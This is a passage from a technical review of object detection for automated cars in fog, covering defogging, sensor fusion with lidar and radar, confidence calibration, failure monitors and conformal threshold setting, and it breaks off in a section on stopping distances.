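Defogging software has to estimate, from the foggy image, how much of the scene's light the fog removed and how much light it added. Older filters use simple rules such as the "dark channel prior", which assumes that most small patches of a clear outdoor image contain a pixel that is very dark in at least one colour channel. Newer methods use neural networks trained on matched pairs of foggy and clear images. Neither approach can restore detail that the camera did not record, but defogging can still help by bringing contrast back to the range the detector was trained on.

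*From Filters to VLMs* (Aryashad, Razmara and colleagues, 2025) tests a range of defogging methods, each used to process images before they reach the same detector, the large version of YOLO11. The test images came from Foggy Cityscapes, at a visibility of about 300 metres, and from the real fog images in ACDC, the Swiss collection. The time per image was measured on large images with an older graphics card.

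| Processing before the detector | mAP, rendered fog | mAP, real fog | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 23.0 | 37.3 | – |
| DehazeFormer, trained on Foggy Cityscapes | 25.6 | 35.6 | 1.25 |
| DehazeFormer, without that training | 23.8 | 38.0 | 1.25 |
| CLAHE, a local contrast filter | 23.8 | 37.7 | 0.06 |
| dark channel prior | 23.7 | 35.1 | 0.29 |
| MITNet, a small defogging network | 22.5 | 28.3 | 0.34 |
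| Flux, an image editor with a detailed prompt | 23.8 | 37.8 | over 30 |

The detector scored 25.6 on the original clear Cityscapes images, so the network trained on rendered fog restored nearly all of the score lost to fog. On real fog, the same network made detection worse than leaving the images unprocessed. Aryashad and colleagues conclude that the network had learned the software's particular way of rendering fog, the same explanation Mohamed and Huang gave for their detectors.

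The best result in real fog was a gain of 0.7 points. ACDC's validation set for fog holds only 100 images, so a difference of that size may be due to chance. In the table by Aryashad and colleagues, the contrast filter CLAHE gains 0.4 points in real fog, over half as much as the best network and in a twentieth of the time, although they write that none of the classical filters kept its advantage there. The detector can start only after DehazeFormer finishes, which takes 1.25 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers 17 metres in that time. Faster hardware and smaller images would shorten the delay.

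Defogged images can look much better without helping a detector. Twelve people and GPT-5, a general-purpose AI model, rated some of the results. Their ratings agreed closely and placed Flux above the trained DehazeFormer for restored visibility, yet in rendered fog the detector scored 1.8 points lower on Flux's images than on DehazeFormer's. Flux generates a plausible clear picture, with no guarantee that it draws a pedestrian where one is standing. The score also depended heavily on the wording of the instruction, falling to 29.5 in real fog with the bare prompt "Remove fog".

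### Adapting while driving

Training and alignment both need foggy images before the car leaves the factory. Test-time adaptation updates the network's weights while the car is driving, using the images its camera is recording. *VLOD-TTA* (2025) describes one of the simplest methods, which updates only the batch-normalisation parameters to make the network's outputs less uncertain. This could repair the mismatch described earlier, in which statistics from clear weather suppress the edge of a coat in fog. But a score can become more certain by rising or falling, so a faint pedestrian with a score of 0.18 might rise above the confidence threshold or drop to zero.

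*FogTTA* (Abedi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of RF-DETR, a transformer-based detector. The teacher, the copy whose detections the car uses, processes a lightly altered version of each new image, and its most confident boxes become provisional labels. The student trains on those labels with a heavily altered version of the same image, using a loss designed for uncertain labels to limit the harm from wrong ones. The teacher's weights then move slightly towards the student's, for example to 99.9% of their old value plus 0.1% of the student's, which keeps one bad image from spoiling the detector.

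The heavy alterations allow the detector to improve. Suppose the teacher finds a pedestrian at 20 metres in fog but misses people at 30. The student has to find the nearer pedestrian in an image with, for example, even lower contrast, which helps it learn to detect people farther away. The scheme is weakest where the teacher finds nothing, because a person it misses gets no provisional label and the student learns to treat that part of the image as background. In fog that hides most pedestrians, adaptation could make the detector more confident that the road is empty.

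Abedi and colleagues report better accuracy and stability than earlier methods, at real-time speed. However, their method runs and trains a second network, which takes more computation than running one. Fog can drift across a road in banks a few hundred metres long, so the method may have only seconds to adjust the weights before the air clears. After some minutes in fog, the weights have changed and the car is running a network that its developer has never tested.

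### Large pretrained models

*Dino-Diffusion Modular Designs Bridge the Cross-Domain Gap in Autonomous Parking* (2025) accepts that training on varied weather works best but argues that collecting enough data for every driving task is too expensive. Large pretrained models are appealing because they have already learned from a huge collection of images and might cope with fog without any new recordings. One such model, DINOv2, learned general image features from 142 million pictures.

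Vision-language detectors look for whatever objects a text prompt names. *Beyond Boundaries* (2025) tested one, Grounding DINO, on Foggy Cityscapes without training it for the task. Its overall score was 34.3, above the 27.6 that a specially adapted detector had reached in 2018. It scored 49.7 for cars, 33.4 for people and only 16.7 for riders. Fog may not be the main reason for the low score on riders, because Cityscapes counts riders separately, whereas in everyday language a person on a bicycle is also a person. Combining Grounding DINO with a detector trained on ordinary Cityscapes images raised the overall score to 52.9, so knowledge of the particular task added more than 18 points even to a very broadly trained model.

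In *Test-Time Adaptive Object Detection with Foundation Model*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adapt a vision-language detector while it is in use. Their method also pairs a teacher model with a student model, but it tunes the text and visual prompts and does not need the original training images.

*Semantically Compatible Knowledge Distillation for Cross-Domain Object Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2026) provides the clearest evidence on model size. Its method uses DINOv2 to label images from the new conditions, then trains a detector on those labels. With the second-largest version of DINOv2, the detector scored 57.6 on Foggy Cityscapes, 4.4 points more than an earlier method that used the largest version. In ACDC's real fog, its lead over the earlier method was 4.0 points.

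Replacing the second-largest version of DINOv2 with one less than a third its size changed the score in real fog by at most 0.3 points. In rain, the larger version scored 4.1 points higher. Once a model is reasonably large, making it larger seems to do little in fog, and how a developer uses it matters more. This agrees with the results on XWOD, where bigger detectors did not consistently beat smaller ones. Pretraining on broad data has raised scores in fog a great deal since 2018, but none of these experiments shows it closing the gap between fog and clear weather.

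End-to-end driving models, which turn camera images directly into a path, could in principle avoid some errors because they do not have to classify an obstacle to steer around it. There is little evidence on how they perform in fog. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, tested such a model in the CARLA simulator with a camera and a lidar. They degraded its inputs in thirteen ways, including mud on the lens, glare and missing lidar returns, and their design drove better than the alternatives. They did not test fog, which differs from most of the thirteen because it covers the whole image and obscures distant objects more than near ones.

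### How fog affects lidar and radar

A lidar measures distance by sending a short pulse of laser light and timing the echo. Fog weakens both the outgoing pulse and the returning echo, so the fraction of light that survives is exp(−2βd), whereas the fraction of contrast that survives in a daytime camera image is exp(−βd). At a visibility of 50 metres, an object 25 metres away keeps 22% of its contrast in a camera image but returns 5% of its clear-air echo. For an object 50 metres away, the figures are 5% and 0.25%.

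Droplets also scatter part of the pulse straight back to the sensor. Droplets just in front of the car can return a stronger echo than a pedestrian farther away. The lidar then records a cloud of false points around the car. Software can filter them out, but this also removes real points.

*A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* measured these effects in the CEREMA chamber with four scanners, two from Velodyne and two from Ibeo. Someone carried a panel that reflects 90% of light through the chamber until the scanners lost it. When visibility was below 40 metres, all four lost it at well under 25 metres. The Velodyne scanners have a specified range of 120 metres in clear air for a target almost as bright. The panels got wet in the fog, which probably made their echoes stronger, so dry objects might disappear sooner. A pedestrian in dark clothes also reflects far less light than the panels.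 Even if a scanner detected an obstacle at 25 metres, a car would have to be travelling below about 48 km/h to stop in time on a dry road.

Adjusting the scanners extended their range by only a few metres. Many lidars can report the last echo of a pulse instead of the strongest, which makes the point more likely to belong to an object and not a droplet. Raising the laser's power also extended the range. In fog, however, the scanner's automatic control used on average only level 5 out of 7, perhaps because it reacted to the strong echoes from nearby droplets. Eye safety limits the power, because all four scanners use a wavelength of 905 nanometres, which can reach the retina. Lasers at 1,550 nanometres can safely be more powerful, but they need more expensive parts, and fog attenuates both wavelengths about equally when visibility is under 500 metres. The tests date from before 2020. Newer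 scanners may do better, although fog also weakens their light on the way out and back.

Radar avoids most of this because its wavelength is long. Automotive radar works at about 77 gigahertz, a wavelength of 3.9 millimetres. The droplets in the chamber's fog are larger than a lidar's wavelength but more than 600 times smaller than the radar's, so they scatter very little of the radar signal. Raindrops can be a millimetre or more across, so heavy rain affects radar more than fog does. When Bijelic and colleagues recorded the same scene with several sensors in the chamber, fog severely degraded the camera and lidar data but left the radar data largely intact.

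Radar provides much less detail than a camera. The radar on the test car had an angular resolution of 1 degree, which at 50 metres is a strip 87 centimetres wide, broader than a pedestrian. One pixel of the car's camera covers 1.8 centimetres at that distance. The radar also scanned in a single horizontal plane and reported at most 100 points at a time. Such data can show that something is 50 metres ahead and how fast it is approaching, since radar measures speed directly, but not whether it is a cyclist or a signpost. Because the data don't include height, an overhead sign can also resemble a stopped car. Newer "4D" radars measure height, but much more coarsely than a camera.

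### Combining the sensors

Sensor fusion aims to combine the camera's detail with the range or robustness of other sensors. Bijelic and colleagues tested it with data from 10,000 kilometres of driving in northern Europe. Their car carried an ordinary camera, a lidar, a radar and a gated camera. The gated camera sends out a flash of infrared light and opens its shutter after a short delay, which keeps out most of the light scattered by nearby droplets. They trained all detectors only on clear-weather data. About 1,000 of the labelled frames show light fog and another 1,000 show dense fog, in which the annotators judged visibility to be below 100 metres. The table gives average precision for cars rated moderately difficult to detect, a category that takes size and occlusion into account.

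| Input to the detector | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| camera | 75.8 | 78.5 | 78.3 |
| gated camera | 62.0 | 69.6 | 66.8 |
| lidar | 57.3 | 54.8 | 25.2 |
| radar | 8.5 | 13.2 | 13.6 |
| all four, simple fusion | 78.0 | 78.7 | 68.5 |
| all four, adaptive fusion | 85.6 | 88.0 | 81.5 |

In dense fog, simple fusion of four sensors did almost 10 points worse than the camera alone. The network had learned in clear weather that every car in the image has matching lidar points. When fog removed those points, the camera and lidar features no longer matched.

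Adaptive fusion weights each region of each sensor's data by its entropy, which measures how much the values in a small patch vary. If p_i is the share of the patch's pixels with brightness i, the entropy is −Σ p_i log p_i. It is zero for an evenly grey patch and high for a detailed one. The network learns from these values which sensor to rely on in each region. Training also switched off sensors at random, so the network had to learn to work without them. Entropy is an imperfect guide because noise also raises it.

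The adaptive network beat the camera alone by 9.8 points in clear weather but by only 3.2 in dense fog, where it was 0.2 points worse for easy cars and 1.7 points better for hard ones. So fusion helped least in the condition for which Bijelic and colleagues had designed it. One reason is that the lidar had little left to contribute. Another is that the camera did slightly better in dense fog than in clear air, as some detectors did on ACDC, so there was no loss for the other sensors to make up. Bijelic and colleagues point out that the foggy scenes may have been simpler, with fewer vehicles hidden behind others, and they attribute the radar's higher score in fog to simpler scenes too. The table covers only cars, and pedestrians are smaller and harder to see.

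*Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* tested fusion on pedestrians, with a detector for camera images and another for lidar points. It leaves both detectors unchanged and combines their confidence scores by Bayes' rule:

odds of a pedestrian = prior odds × L_camera × L_lidar

Each L is a likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more often the detector gives this score where a pedestrian is standing than where nobody is. Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 10 and the camera's score is 15 times more common with a pedestrian present. The camera alone gives odds of 1.5, so the software reports a pedestrian. In clear air, a weak lidar score might have a ratio of 0.25, which lowers the odds to 0.375, and the software reports nobody. But in fog, a weak lidar score is likely even if someone is there. The ratio should then be close to 1, say 0.9, which gives odds of 1.35,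 and the software still reports the pedestrian. The method trains a small network to make this correction from the part of the camera image around each candidate.

The rule multiplies the ratios, assuming that the two detectors err independently. Fog breaks this assumption because it weakens both the camera image and the lidar echo of the same pedestrian. Accounting for local conditions reduces the problem but may not remove it. The next table gives average precision for pedestrians from KITTI, with simulated fog in both the images and the lidar data.

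| Visibility | Camera | Lidar | Fusion without correction | Fusion with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear air | 43 | 45 | 59 | 61 |
| 75 m | 41 | 33 | 52 | 57 |
| 50 m | 39 | 29 | 48 | 55 |
| 30 m | 37 | 20 | 43 | 50 |

Here even uncorrected fusion beat the camera alone at every density. Two separate detectors with combined scores seem to tolerate the loss of one sensor better than a single network that relies on matching features from both. The correction added 7 points in the two denser fogs. Part of that gain probably came from training, since the correction network was trained on the same three fog densities used in the test, while the uncorrected ratios came only from clear weather.

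The camera's result should be read with caution, because its score fell by only 14% at a visibility of 30 metres, whereas the detector in FogDrive lost 61% at 50 metres. The pedestrians in KITTI may stand closer to the car, or the simulated fog may degrade the images too little. If real fog of that density lowered the camera's score more, the fused score would be lower too.

Both methods decide how much to rely on a sensor in each region of the scene, which Tao and colleagues argue is essential. A drop of water spoils only one patch of a camera image, and a system that could only accept or reject the whole image would either use the spoiled patch or discard clear views of other things, such as a traffic light. They train their network on simulated faults with exact maps of the damage, from which it learns to estimate the reliability of each region.

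### Cameras alone or several sensors

Carmakers disagree about whether automated cars need sensors other than cameras. Tesla, the best-known advocate of using cameras alone, removed radar from its cars. US regulators later opened an investigation into crashes involving its driving system in poor visibility. Most companies that run robotaxis combine cameras with lidar and radar.

Supporters of using cameras alone often point out that people drive with two eyes and no laser, and that road signs, markings and brake lights are designed to be seen. This shows that sight can be enough for driving, but not that current detectors use it as well as people do. The argument is also weaker in dense fog, where a radar may still receive an echo from a pedestrian whom neither a driver nor a camera can make out.

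Advocates of camera-based driving can argue that a car, like a sensible driver, can slow down until it is able to stop within the distance it can see. That may well be enough on a slow urban street. On a motorway, however, a car that slows to 48 km/h risks being hit from behind. Any car that relies on slowing down must also detect when its view has shortened.

A stronger argument against using several sensors is that they can conflict. If the radar indicates an obstacle and the camera shows an open road, the software has to decide which is right, and a wrong decision means either a collision or hard braking for an overhead sign. In dense fog, adding three sensors through simple fusion made the detector worse, which supports this argument. Supporters of several sensors can reply that adaptive fusion removed the damage in the same test, and that a conflict is useful information. A car with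 only cameras avoids such conflicts, but it has no other sensor to reveal a camera error.

Cost is the third argument for cameras. *Dino-Diffusion Modular Designs* cites it as a reason for vision-only systems, while accepting that fusion makes a system more robust. Each sensor adds parts, wiring, calibration and computing to every car sold. A robotaxi that carries passengers all day can recover these costs far more easily than a private car can. But a camera-only developer has to spend some of the savings on more images of rare weather to reach the same reliability.

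The main argument for using several sensors is that they fail in different conditions. Lidar works in the dark, radar works in fog, and neither is blinded by a low sun as a camera is. In fog, though, the benefit depends heavily on which sensors the car has. Cameras and lidar both use light and lose range in fog, so lidar is a poor backup when a camera most needs one. Radar keeps its range but returned too little detail to find cars reliably by itself. The most encouraging result for combining sensors comes from SAMFusion, an earlier system cited in *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion*. It used an ordinary camera, a gated camera, lidar and radar, and gained 17.2 points for distant pedestrians in fog.

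None of these experiments compares two complete cars in the same fog, one with only cameras and one with cameras and radar. Detection scores don't count a radar echo that the software cannot identify. A planner could still use that echo to brake gently for an unknown object 80 metres ahead, which would give the car more time to identify the object with its camera.

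## Whether a system can tell that it cannot see

Degradation detection warns a car when its sensors can no longer see well enough. The object detector's own confidence scores are of limited use for this warning because they apply only to the boxes it produced, not to objects it missed.

### A missed object has no score

If fog hides a cyclist and the detector draws no box there, the software has no confidence score to check. Lowering the confidence threshold recovers some of the missed road users, but not all. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026), a preprint whose evaluation is not yet complete, reports that between 11% and 18% of the labelled objects had no correct box from YOLOv8x even at a threshold of 0.001.

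The scores of the other boxes in the frame don't help either. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested whether a low top score in a frame signals that the detector has missed something. They ran a lidar detector on the public driving dataset nuScenes and measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen frame with a miss ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen frame without one. The top score gave 0.436, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The researchers think this is because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, and in a crowded frame at least one object usually gets a high score.

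### Calibration counts only the boxes that exist

A detector is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the boxes with a score near 0.8 are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. Researchers sort the boxes into bins by score, take the gap between the average score and the share of correct boxes in each bin, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |share correct in bin m − average score in bin m|

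Here n_m is the number of boxes in bin m and N is the total. Suppose a detector returns 100 boxes. Sixty have an average score of 0.9, and 48 of these (80%) are correct. The other forty have an average score of 0.3, and 16 of these (40%) are correct. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.1. The detector has found 64 road users. The ECE is the same whether the scenes contained 70 road users, of which the detector missed 6, or 200, of which it missed 136.

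Mahin and colleagues computed the ECE of their five detectors, all trained in clear weather, on the same images as their detection scores:

| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.244 | 0.284 | 0.237 | 0.256 |
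| DETR | 0.438 | 0.531 | 0.548 | 0.539 | 0.579 |

By this measure, YOLO11m was more trustworthy at night than on a clear day, although it found only 36% of the people at night. Mahin and colleagues read the low values as a sign that the models' confidence is reliable in bad weather, but that can be true only of the boxes the YOLO models drew.

Even for those boxes, the comparison between detectors is uncertain, because Mahin and colleagues do not state the lowest score they counted. If the detector in the example also returned 900 wrong boxes, each with a score of 0.005, its ECE would fall from 0.1 to about 0.015, close to the YOLO values, but the boxes a car would use would not change. DETR's high ECE looks more like a real problem. Fewer than 40% of its boxes in fog were correct in any class. If the ECE covers the same boxes, scores that were too low could only produce an error below 0.4,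 so many scores must have been too high for the error to reach 0.53.

Developers can recalibrate scores after training. Isotonic regression, for example, replaces each score with the share of boxes that were correct at about that score in a set of labelled images, while keeping the boxes in the same order. Taylor and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kuzucu and others in which this cut calibration error on Foggy Cityscapes from 18.5 to 10.0, using a measure that also accounts for box position. Fog still made the boxes less accurate. They also cite a 2023 study by Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, in which a Faster R-CNN was trained on one driving dataset and tested on another at a fixed threshold. Only 13% of its boxes were wrong, but it missed 58% of the objects, and recalibration could not recover them.

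A vision-language model answers questions about an image, so it can at least be offered the answer "I cannot tell". *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (Fauzan and Surya, 2026) tested five small models on 1,000 everyday photographs with fog rendered into them. The models had to name the object inside a red box, choosing from four options. Qwen3-VL-2B was right 99% of the time in clear images and 38% of the time at a visibility of about 6 metres. (The paper gives this as 7.8 metres because it defines visibility by 2% contrast instead of 5%.) In the thickest fog its accuracy fell to 25%, the same as guessing, but its average confidence was 0.81, close to the 0.82 it had for a blank grey image.

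When Fauzan and Surya added the option "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", one model chose it for 85% of the questions at a visibility of 6 metres. When the option was worded "I don't know", the model chose it for only 53%. On yes-or-no questions, such as whether the object was a bicycle, four of the five models picked "cannot tell" at most 10% of the time at that visibility, and on a blank image they nearly always answered "no". A detector answers much the same kind of question at every position in the image, and in fog it also defaults to "no". The photographs were not driving scenes and the models were small, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a car would perform, but the effect of the wording suggests that a system needs an explicit output for "too unclear".

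### Estimating visibility from the camera

A monitor can measure the fog instead of judging the detector. The fog equation allows this if the camera sees the same object at two known distances. In fog with a brightness of 200, the dark coat from the earlier example has a brightness of 192 at 50 metres and 164 at 25 metres. These values differ from the fog's brightness by 8 and 36, a ratio of 4.5, so β = ln 4.5 / 25, or 0.06 per metre, and the visibility is 50 metres.

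The result depends heavily on the fog's own brightness. If the software assumes 205 instead of 200, the ratio becomes 41 to 13, β falls to 0.046 and the estimated visibility rises to 65 metres. *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (Ding, Mota and colleagues, 2025) avoids fixing the brightness first. Mapping software uses two side-by-side cameras on a car to track landmarks, such as the corner of a sign, from frame to frame and compute their distances. Each landmark seen in at least four frames gives a series of distances and brightnesses. The method then finds the values of fog density, fog brightness and each landmark's clear-air brightness that together best fit all the series. It repeats the calculation every five metres the car travels.

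Ding and colleagues tested this on three sets of computer-generated or simulated driving scenes, with fog rendered at visibilities from 30 to 80 metres. The root-mean-square error in β was 9%, 11% and 21%, compared with 27%, 17% and 28% for their improved version of the best earlier method. When the true visibility is 50 metres, a β that is 20% too low gives a visibility estimate of 62 metres, and one that is 20% too high gives 42 metres.

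The method works poorly where the mapping software does, such as on country roads with few distinct features or among vehicles moving at the same speed as the car. In one simulated town, at a visibility of 30 metres, the software lost track of its position and produced no estimate. A car could treat that loss as a warning, but it would have no estimate to base its speed on.

There is less evidence from real roads. Ding and colleagues recorded 43 minutes of driving in real fog and found that their method distinguished thin fog from thick better than older methods did, and tracked the change as the car entered a denser patch. They had no instrument to measure the true visibility, so the size of the error in real fog is unknown. The method also works only by day. Even a perfect visibility estimate would not show how far away a given detector starts to miss pedestrians.

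### Unfamiliar images and predicted misses

Another kind of monitor looks for images unlike those in the training set. A simple version stores the features that the detector computed for each training image. It then measures the distance from a new image's features to, for example, the fifth-closest stored set, and raises an alarm if that distance is large.

However, a detector can miss objects in a familiar image and find them all in an unfamiliar one. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested how well three such monitors could identify photographs in which YOLOv8l had missed at least one person. On ordinary COCO photographs, the best monitor reached an AUROC of 0.54, hardly better than guessing. It averaged 0.69 on COCO-O, the collection of unusual images that includes a weather category.

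Zimmermann and colleagues then trained a monitor directly on the detector's misses. It combines the detector's features with those of DINO, a large pretrained image model, and compares the result with DINO's features alone. It converts both to vectors of 64 numbers. Training makes the two vectors point in similar directions for images in which the detector found everyone, and in different directions for the others. The monitor raises an alarm when the angle between them is large. It reached an AUROC of 0.93 on ordinary photographs and 0.80 on the unusual ones.

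Each monitor used a threshold that rejected 5% of the ordinary images in which the detector missed nobody, and that threshold stayed the same for all other images. The table shows the share of people the detector found in the images each monitor let through.

| Monitor | Ordinary photographs | Weather photographs |
|---|---|---|
| none | 64.3% | 66.1% |
| distance to training images | 65.1% | 68.3% |
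| trained on misses, with DINO | 84.5% | 71.4% |

In bad weather most of the advantage disappeared, and the detector still missed 29% of the people in images that the monitor had accepted as safe. Part of the gain may come from rejecting crowded images, where at least one miss is likely. A car can't discard a difficult frame as this test does, because it still has to drive through the scene. The monitor also runs a second large network, and Zimmermann and colleagues leave the resulting delay to future work.

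### Watching several frames

Yatbaz and colleagues designed the monitor TRIM for driving. For each filter in the detector, TRIM reduces the outputs over the whole scene, called activations, to five numbers: the average, the standard deviation, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles. A small network uses these numbers from the last four frames, which span 1.5 seconds, to estimate the probability of a miss. A frame counts as a failure if at least one road user up to 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side has no matching box within 3 metres.

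Of the 6,019 test frames, 15% were failures. The last two columns are calculated for 1,000 frames with the same share of failures.

| Failures that raise an alarm | Good frames that raise an alarm | Correct alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 76 | 203 |
| 80% | 50% | 122 | 425 |
| 90% | 64% | 137 | 544 |
| 95% | 76% | 145 | 643 |

At two frames a second, a car set to catch 80% of the failures would get about one false alarm a second while its detector was working properly. Using four frames instead of one helped only slightly, raising the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704 and cutting the false alarm rate at the strictest setting from 82% to 76%.

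Yatbaz and colleagues also trained versions of the monitor to predict failures before they happened. The version that predicted half a second ahead caught 75% of failures, with false alarms in 46% of the good frames. The version that predicted 2.5 seconds ahead also caught 75%, with false alarms in 49%. A 2.5-second warning would be valuable because a car at 50 km/h covers 35 metres in that time. But some of these failures had probably already begun when the alarm sounded, as Yatbaz and colleagues acknowledge, because the detector often still misses the same object two seconds later. The detector used lidar, and the test did not single out fog.

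A more direct use of several frames is to look for objects that vanish. If the tracker has followed a pedestrian for a second and the box then disappears with no other object in front of it, the software can raise an alarm and tell the planner where the person was. TRIM does not do this, since it never refers to particular objects. In fog, the car usually approaches a pedestrian from a distance at which the detector finds nothing, so there is no track to lose. The check would also raise an alarm when a car ahead drives off into the fog, even though this poses no danger. It may be more useful to record the distance at which new objects first appear. If that distance drops from 80 metres to 25 over a few minutes, the system probably cannot see as far as before, although an empty road gives no readings.

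### Disagreement between models or sensors

A monitor can also compare two detectors, or a camera with a radar, and raise an alarm when one reports an object that the other doesn't. This works less well when both tend to miss the same objects. Suppose a camera and a second sensor each miss 40 of 100 pedestrians. If the misses are independent, both miss 16, and the comparison reveals the other 24 of the camera's misses. If fog hides the same people from both, they might share 35 misses. The comparison would then reveal only 5 of the camera's misses, and the monitor would raise no alarm for the other 35 because the two sensors agree.

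Two networks given the same foggy image are likely to miss many of the same objects, as are a camera and a lidar in fog. Radar is a better check on a camera, but every unidentified echo is a possible false alarm. Yatbaz and colleagues add that extra sensors are not always worth their cost if the car uses them only for monitoring. If the car already has a radar for other purposes, the comparison adds little cost.

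### Setting the threshold from a budget of misses

Conformal risk control takes misses as given and tries to limit how many there are. It uses labelled calibration images to set the confidence threshold so that the expected share of missed objects stays within a budget, α. For each image i and threshold τ, the loss L_i(τ) is the share of the labelled objects that have no correct box with a score of at least τ. R(τ) is the average loss over the n calibration images. The method picks the highest τ for which:

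(n × R(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 is the loss assigned to the next image the car will meet. Its actual loss is not yet known, so the formula uses the worst case, in which the detector misses everything in the image. If the new image is drawn in the same way as the calibration images, it is equally likely to be any one of the n + 1, so its expected loss is the average over all of them, which the formula keeps within α. The full proof also requires that the loss never rise as the threshold falls, which holds because a lower threshold only adds boxes.

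With 99 calibration images and a budget of 20%, the average loss can be at most 19 / 99, or 19.2%. If the detector misses 34% of objects at a threshold of 0.25, 24% at 0.10 and 19% at 0.05, only the 0.05 threshold meets this limit. With nine images, the limit would be 11%, so a small calibration set requires a lower threshold and causes more false alarms.

Taylor and colleagues applied this to YOLOv8x with a budget of 20%. They used driving images from BDD100K and photographs from DAWN taken in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms. They randomly split the DAWN photographs into calibration and test halves 200 times.

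| Test images | Calibration images | Objects missed | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, fog | all four conditions together | 25.1% | – |
| DAWN, each condition | same condition | 18.8–19.4% | 1.6–6.2 |
| BDD100K, night | clear days | 28–36% | – |
| BDD100K, night | same condition | within budget | 43–117 |

The single threshold exceeded the miss budget for fog in 98% of the splits. Separate thresholds stayed within it, but at night the detector could meet a budget of one miss in five only by adding dozens of false boxes to every image. A tracker would remove the false boxes that don't recur from frame to frame, but it would also remove some of the faint pedestrians that the low threshold had recovered. No threshold can meet a budget smaller than the share of objects that never get a box.

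Like mAP, the guarantee does not weight misses by danger, so missing a parked car 80 metres away counts as much toward the allowed misses as missing a child in front of the bumper.

Taylor and colleagues instead propose letting the developer choose λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. If p is the probability that a box is real, the expected loss, measured in false alarms, is 1 − p for keeping the box and λp for dropping it. Keeping it is therefore at least as good whenever p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ). With λ at 10, the software keeps every box with a probability of at least 9.1%.

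This rule needs well-calibrated probabilities. Taylor and colleagues fitted their probabilities on BDD100K, where they were almost perfectly calibrated. In DAWN's fog images, however, 17% of the boxes with probabilities near the 9.1% cutoff were real. The probabilities were therefore too low, and the software would discard boxes in fog that it should keep. Taylor and colleagues plan to add a conformal limit on misses to this rule but have not yet reported results for it.

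### Why weather strains the guarantee

Conformal risk control assumes that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. Shuffled photographs from one collection satisfy this assumption, but successive images from a drive do not, because weather persists from one image to the next. Suppose 98% of the calibration images are clear, with 18% of objects missed, and 2% are foggy, with 80% missed. The average is 19.2%, which is within the allowed limit. A car that enters a fog bank then misses 80% of road users in image after image until it leaves. The guarantee still holds on average over all driving, but it does not limit the miss rate in fog.

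The theory allows for some mismatch between the calibration and test images, but Taylor and colleagues note that the limit on expected misses loosens in proportion to the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Clear and foggy images are so easy to tell apart that the distance is close to 1, which makes the limit useless, as with the adaptation bound. Giving more weight to calibration images that resemble the current one can help, but how much the remaining mismatch loosens the limit is unknown in practice.

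Calibrating separately for fog is more practical, and Taylor and colleagues' results support it. But it still assumes that the calibration images resemble those the car will encounter. A threshold set in fog with a visibility of 200 metres may fail at 50, and DAWN's 256 usable fog images come from the web rather than from a single car's camera. The system also needs a way to choose the right threshold. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate the weather from the camera image alone and could not isolate fog, so their method depends on a weather label from another source.

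### Slowing down, handing over or stopping

An alarm is useful only if the car can respond safely. The possible responses differ in how much time they need and how much harm they cause when the alarm is false. None of the tests above connects a monitor to a moving car, so comparing these responses has to rely on reasoning rather than test results.

Slowing down is the mildest response and the quickest to begin. Gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared takes a car from 50 to 30 km/h in 2.8 seconds, over about 31 metres. The lower speed shortens the car's stopping distance and gives the detector more frames in which to find someone. A false alarm delays the trip by a few seconds. An estimate of visibility suits this response well because the car can match its speed to the estimate, with a margin for error. In fast traffic, though, braking for a false alarm once a second would be dangerous,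 and no speed is low enough if the detector misses people however close they are.

Handing over to the driver takes longer. If someone who has been reading needs ten seconds to look up, understand the road and take the wheel, a car at 100 km/h covers 278 metres first, so a warning 2.5 seconds ahead is far too late. The car would have to act on the first signs of fog and keep driving safely until the driver takes over. In driver assistance the human is supposed to be watching already, so an alert such as the one from Tesla's degradation detection mainly has to come before the car reaches the hazard. But the driver looks through the same fog, and may stop paying attention after enough false alarms. Zimmermann and colleagues mention asking a human operator instead, which a robotaxi company could do remotely, but an operator who sees only the car's camera images has no better view than the detector.

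Stopping is the last resort for a vehicle with no driver. It protects people ahead of the car but puts its passengers at risk from traffic behind, especially in a motorway lane where other drivers can't see far either. Pulling over to the hard shoulder is safer, but the car has to find a free space using the same perception system that has just been judged unreliable. A stop triggered by a false alarm can also block the road. Stopping should therefore require much stronger evidence than slowing down, such as a low visibility reading that persists while the car is already braking. On present results, a monitor like TRIM could justify slightly more cautious driving but not a stop.

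## Crashes, stoppages and investigations of vehicles on the road

A missed pedestrian comes to no harm if the detector finds the same person a moment later and the car still has room to stop. Whether it has depends on its speed, the distance at which it first detects the person, and the delay before the brakes come on. A car travelling at v metres per second covers vt metres during a response time of t seconds. If it then brakes at a metres per second squared, it needs another v²/2a metres to stop. Setting the total equal to the detection distance d gives the highest speed from which the car can stop in time:

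v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

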